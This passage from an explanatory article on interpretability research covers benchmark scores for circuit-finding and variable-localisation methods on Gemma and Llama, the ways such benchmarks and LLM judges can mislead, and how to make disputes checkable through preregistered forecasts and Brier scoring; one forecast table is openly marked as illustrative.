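If the gap is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. One of the two scores measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, random circuits scored 0.75 on this measure and several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. These methods have clearly located something important. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that locating a circuit is not the same as explaining it.

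The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as a city's continent. The score is the percentage of patches that change the answer as expected. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B at each method's best layer:

| What researchers patch | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 93 |
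| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 84 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 81 |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| The whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 77 |

"Neurons" here are the individual entries of the activation. Latents did about as well as neurons on continent and language, and clearly worse on the other two variables. This contradicts the hope that latents are generally better units for locating what a model represents. It fits Peng and colleagues' argument that autoencoders handle known concepts poorly, but it can't test their claim about discovery, because the researchers specify every variable in advance.

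The scores seem to favour the defenders of DAS, but DAS trains its directions to maximise the same measure the benchmark uses. Geiger, who introduced DAS, also co-led the benchmark. The dispute over interpretability illusions also showed that a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered this part of the competition. That team added a non-linear step to DAS, which raised the best score for countries on Llama 3.1 8B from 64 to 79. The organisers warn that very flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have.

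*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides activations into regions and learns how they vary within each one. On Gemma it scored 86 for continents and 80 for the position of the correct option. Like an autoencoder, it learns its units without labels and needs labels only to select the relevant ones, so a lack of labels can't fully explain the autoencoders' low scores. However, these results come from validation data, not the private test set.

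### How a benchmark can mislead

A proxy can improve while the thing people care about doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and only one latent active at a time. It could give each activation its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything.

People can also tune a method to the test. SAEBench reports its unlearning score on the same questions it uses to pick the best of 16 settings, so a good score may be partly luck. Private test data reduce this problem, but a high score may still not measure what people think it does. Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating their low scores for locating the carried 1 in addition would "require genuine progress". A year later, Sutter and colleagues seemed to locate the carried 1 by patching, but in coordinates that the model hardly needed.

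Automatic judges have their own problems. In SAEBench's interpretability test, GPT-4o mini writes a label for a latent and then uses it to predict which of 14 texts activate the latent. Ten of the texts are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right on 10 of the 14 texts, or 71%. The average of 84% that Chanin measured for one autoencoder is less impressive against that baseline. Using the same model for both steps could also reward labels that make sense to GPT-4o mini but not to people, although earlier research found that such judgements correlated with human ones.

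A judge's ratings also depend on the labels it receives. Shafran and colleagues reported that their regions usually steered better than autoencoder latents, but they labelled the regions with their own procedure and took the latents' labels from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's labels had already put autoencoders at a disadvantage in AxBench, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

Finally, a weak baseline can make a method look necessary. Earlier work suggested that circuits made of autoencoder latents could be much smaller than circuits made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison had used the outputs of MLP blocks rather than the neurons inside them. Switching to those neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap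 with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form.

### The parts of a checkable reply

A defender can avoid most of these problems by settling the details before anyone runs the test. The table shows two real replies rewritten this way. In the first, Smith and colleagues, who had used sparse autoencoders to find faults in their own datasets, predicted that the method would still be useful in some situations. In the second, Peng and colleagues argued, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, that prompting beats steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

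**Both rewritten replies are illustrations. None of these researchers has made these forecasts, and the details are made up.**

| Part | Sparse autoencoders | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the misleading pattern hidden in each of 100 new datasets, with 20 minutes for each | Make a model write about 200 new concepts, by prompting or by turning up latents |
| Metric | Share of patterns that investigators name correctly | Harmonic mean of ratings for concept and fluency |
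| Baseline | Inspecting a logistic regression probe | Prompting |
| Model | Gemma 3 27B, with the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders | Gemma 2 9B before and after chat training |
| Threshold | Autoencoders find at least 15 percentage points more patterns | Prompting's lead before chat training is at most half its lead afterwards |
| Date | Results by 30 June 2027 | Results by 31 March 2027 |
| Probability | 65% | 70% |
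| Who runs the test | A team that has published on neither side | The same, with people checking a sample of the judge's ratings |
| Concession if it fails | "We will stop recommending autoencoders for finding faults in datasets" | "We will stop giving chat training as the main reason that prompting wins" |

The threshold has to be larger than the differences that chance would often produce. If investigators find about half the patterns with either tool, the standard error of the gap is about 7 percentage points, so a 15-point threshold is roughly twice that. The concession makes it harder to say afterwards that the test was never relevant.

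The forecast about steering also has to account for existing results. Shafran and colleagues tested models without chat training, prompting them by starting the text with a sentence that announced the concept, and prompting still beat the autoencoders. Chat training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a forecast that prompting will win again would earn no credit because that result is already known. It is still unclear how much of prompting's lead comes from chat training, so the threshold compares the lead in models with and without it.

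### Scoring stated probabilities

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared penalty already applied to one forecast about contrast-consistent search:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's Brier score is the average penalty over all their forecasts, and lower is better. If we treat the critics' "more than 95%" as exactly 95%, the penalties for their two forecasts are:

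| Stated probability | If the forecast comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

If both forecasts come true, the critics' average Brier score is about 0.05. If only the first does, it is about 0.25, which is what someone who gave both a 50% chance would score.

Under this score, defenders minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a defender thinks a forecast has a 70% chance of success, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 95% to sound confident raises it to 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%.

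It takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster this way. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 70% should expect 14 to come true, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Forecasters can also get a low penalty by forecasting only things that are almost certain. Comparing both sides on the same question is therefore more informative. If a defender gives a 70% chance of success and a critic gives 20%, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.64 after a success, and 0.49 and 0.04 after a failure.

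### Preregistration and joint tests

Preregistration means publishing a study's design and analysis plan before collecting the data. This makes it harder to change the threshold or the baseline after seeing the results. Pinto registered a method for steering agents in advance, which made its failure easy to recognise.

In a joint test, critics and defenders also agree on the design, which makes it harder for the losing side to call the test unfair. The nearest examples in this field are two benchmarks. Marks and Nanda, who disagreed about Google DeepMind's harmful-request test, supervised SAEBench together. The team behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark included Geiger, a co-author of AxBench, as well as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who soon afterwards published a reply to AxBench. But neither benchmark paper gives probabilities from the two sides for how the methods would score.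 In the dispute over XOR, Marks and Shah stated opposing expectations before Marks ran the experiment, but they hadn't agreed on the design.

A full joint test would combine the two, and it needn't take much compute. SAEBench takes about two hours per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card, after a few hours of setup. Agreeing on the design could take much longer, and the two sides might settle on a task that neither cares much about.

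Preregistration can also hinder exploration. If Farrell and colleagues had committed to setting latents to zero, they would have recorded a failure and might have missed that negative values worked. Holding back some data for a later forecast avoids this problem but makes the test smaller. Holding back half of the 172 questions would have left 86 for the forecast, and with an accuracy near 50% the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points either way.
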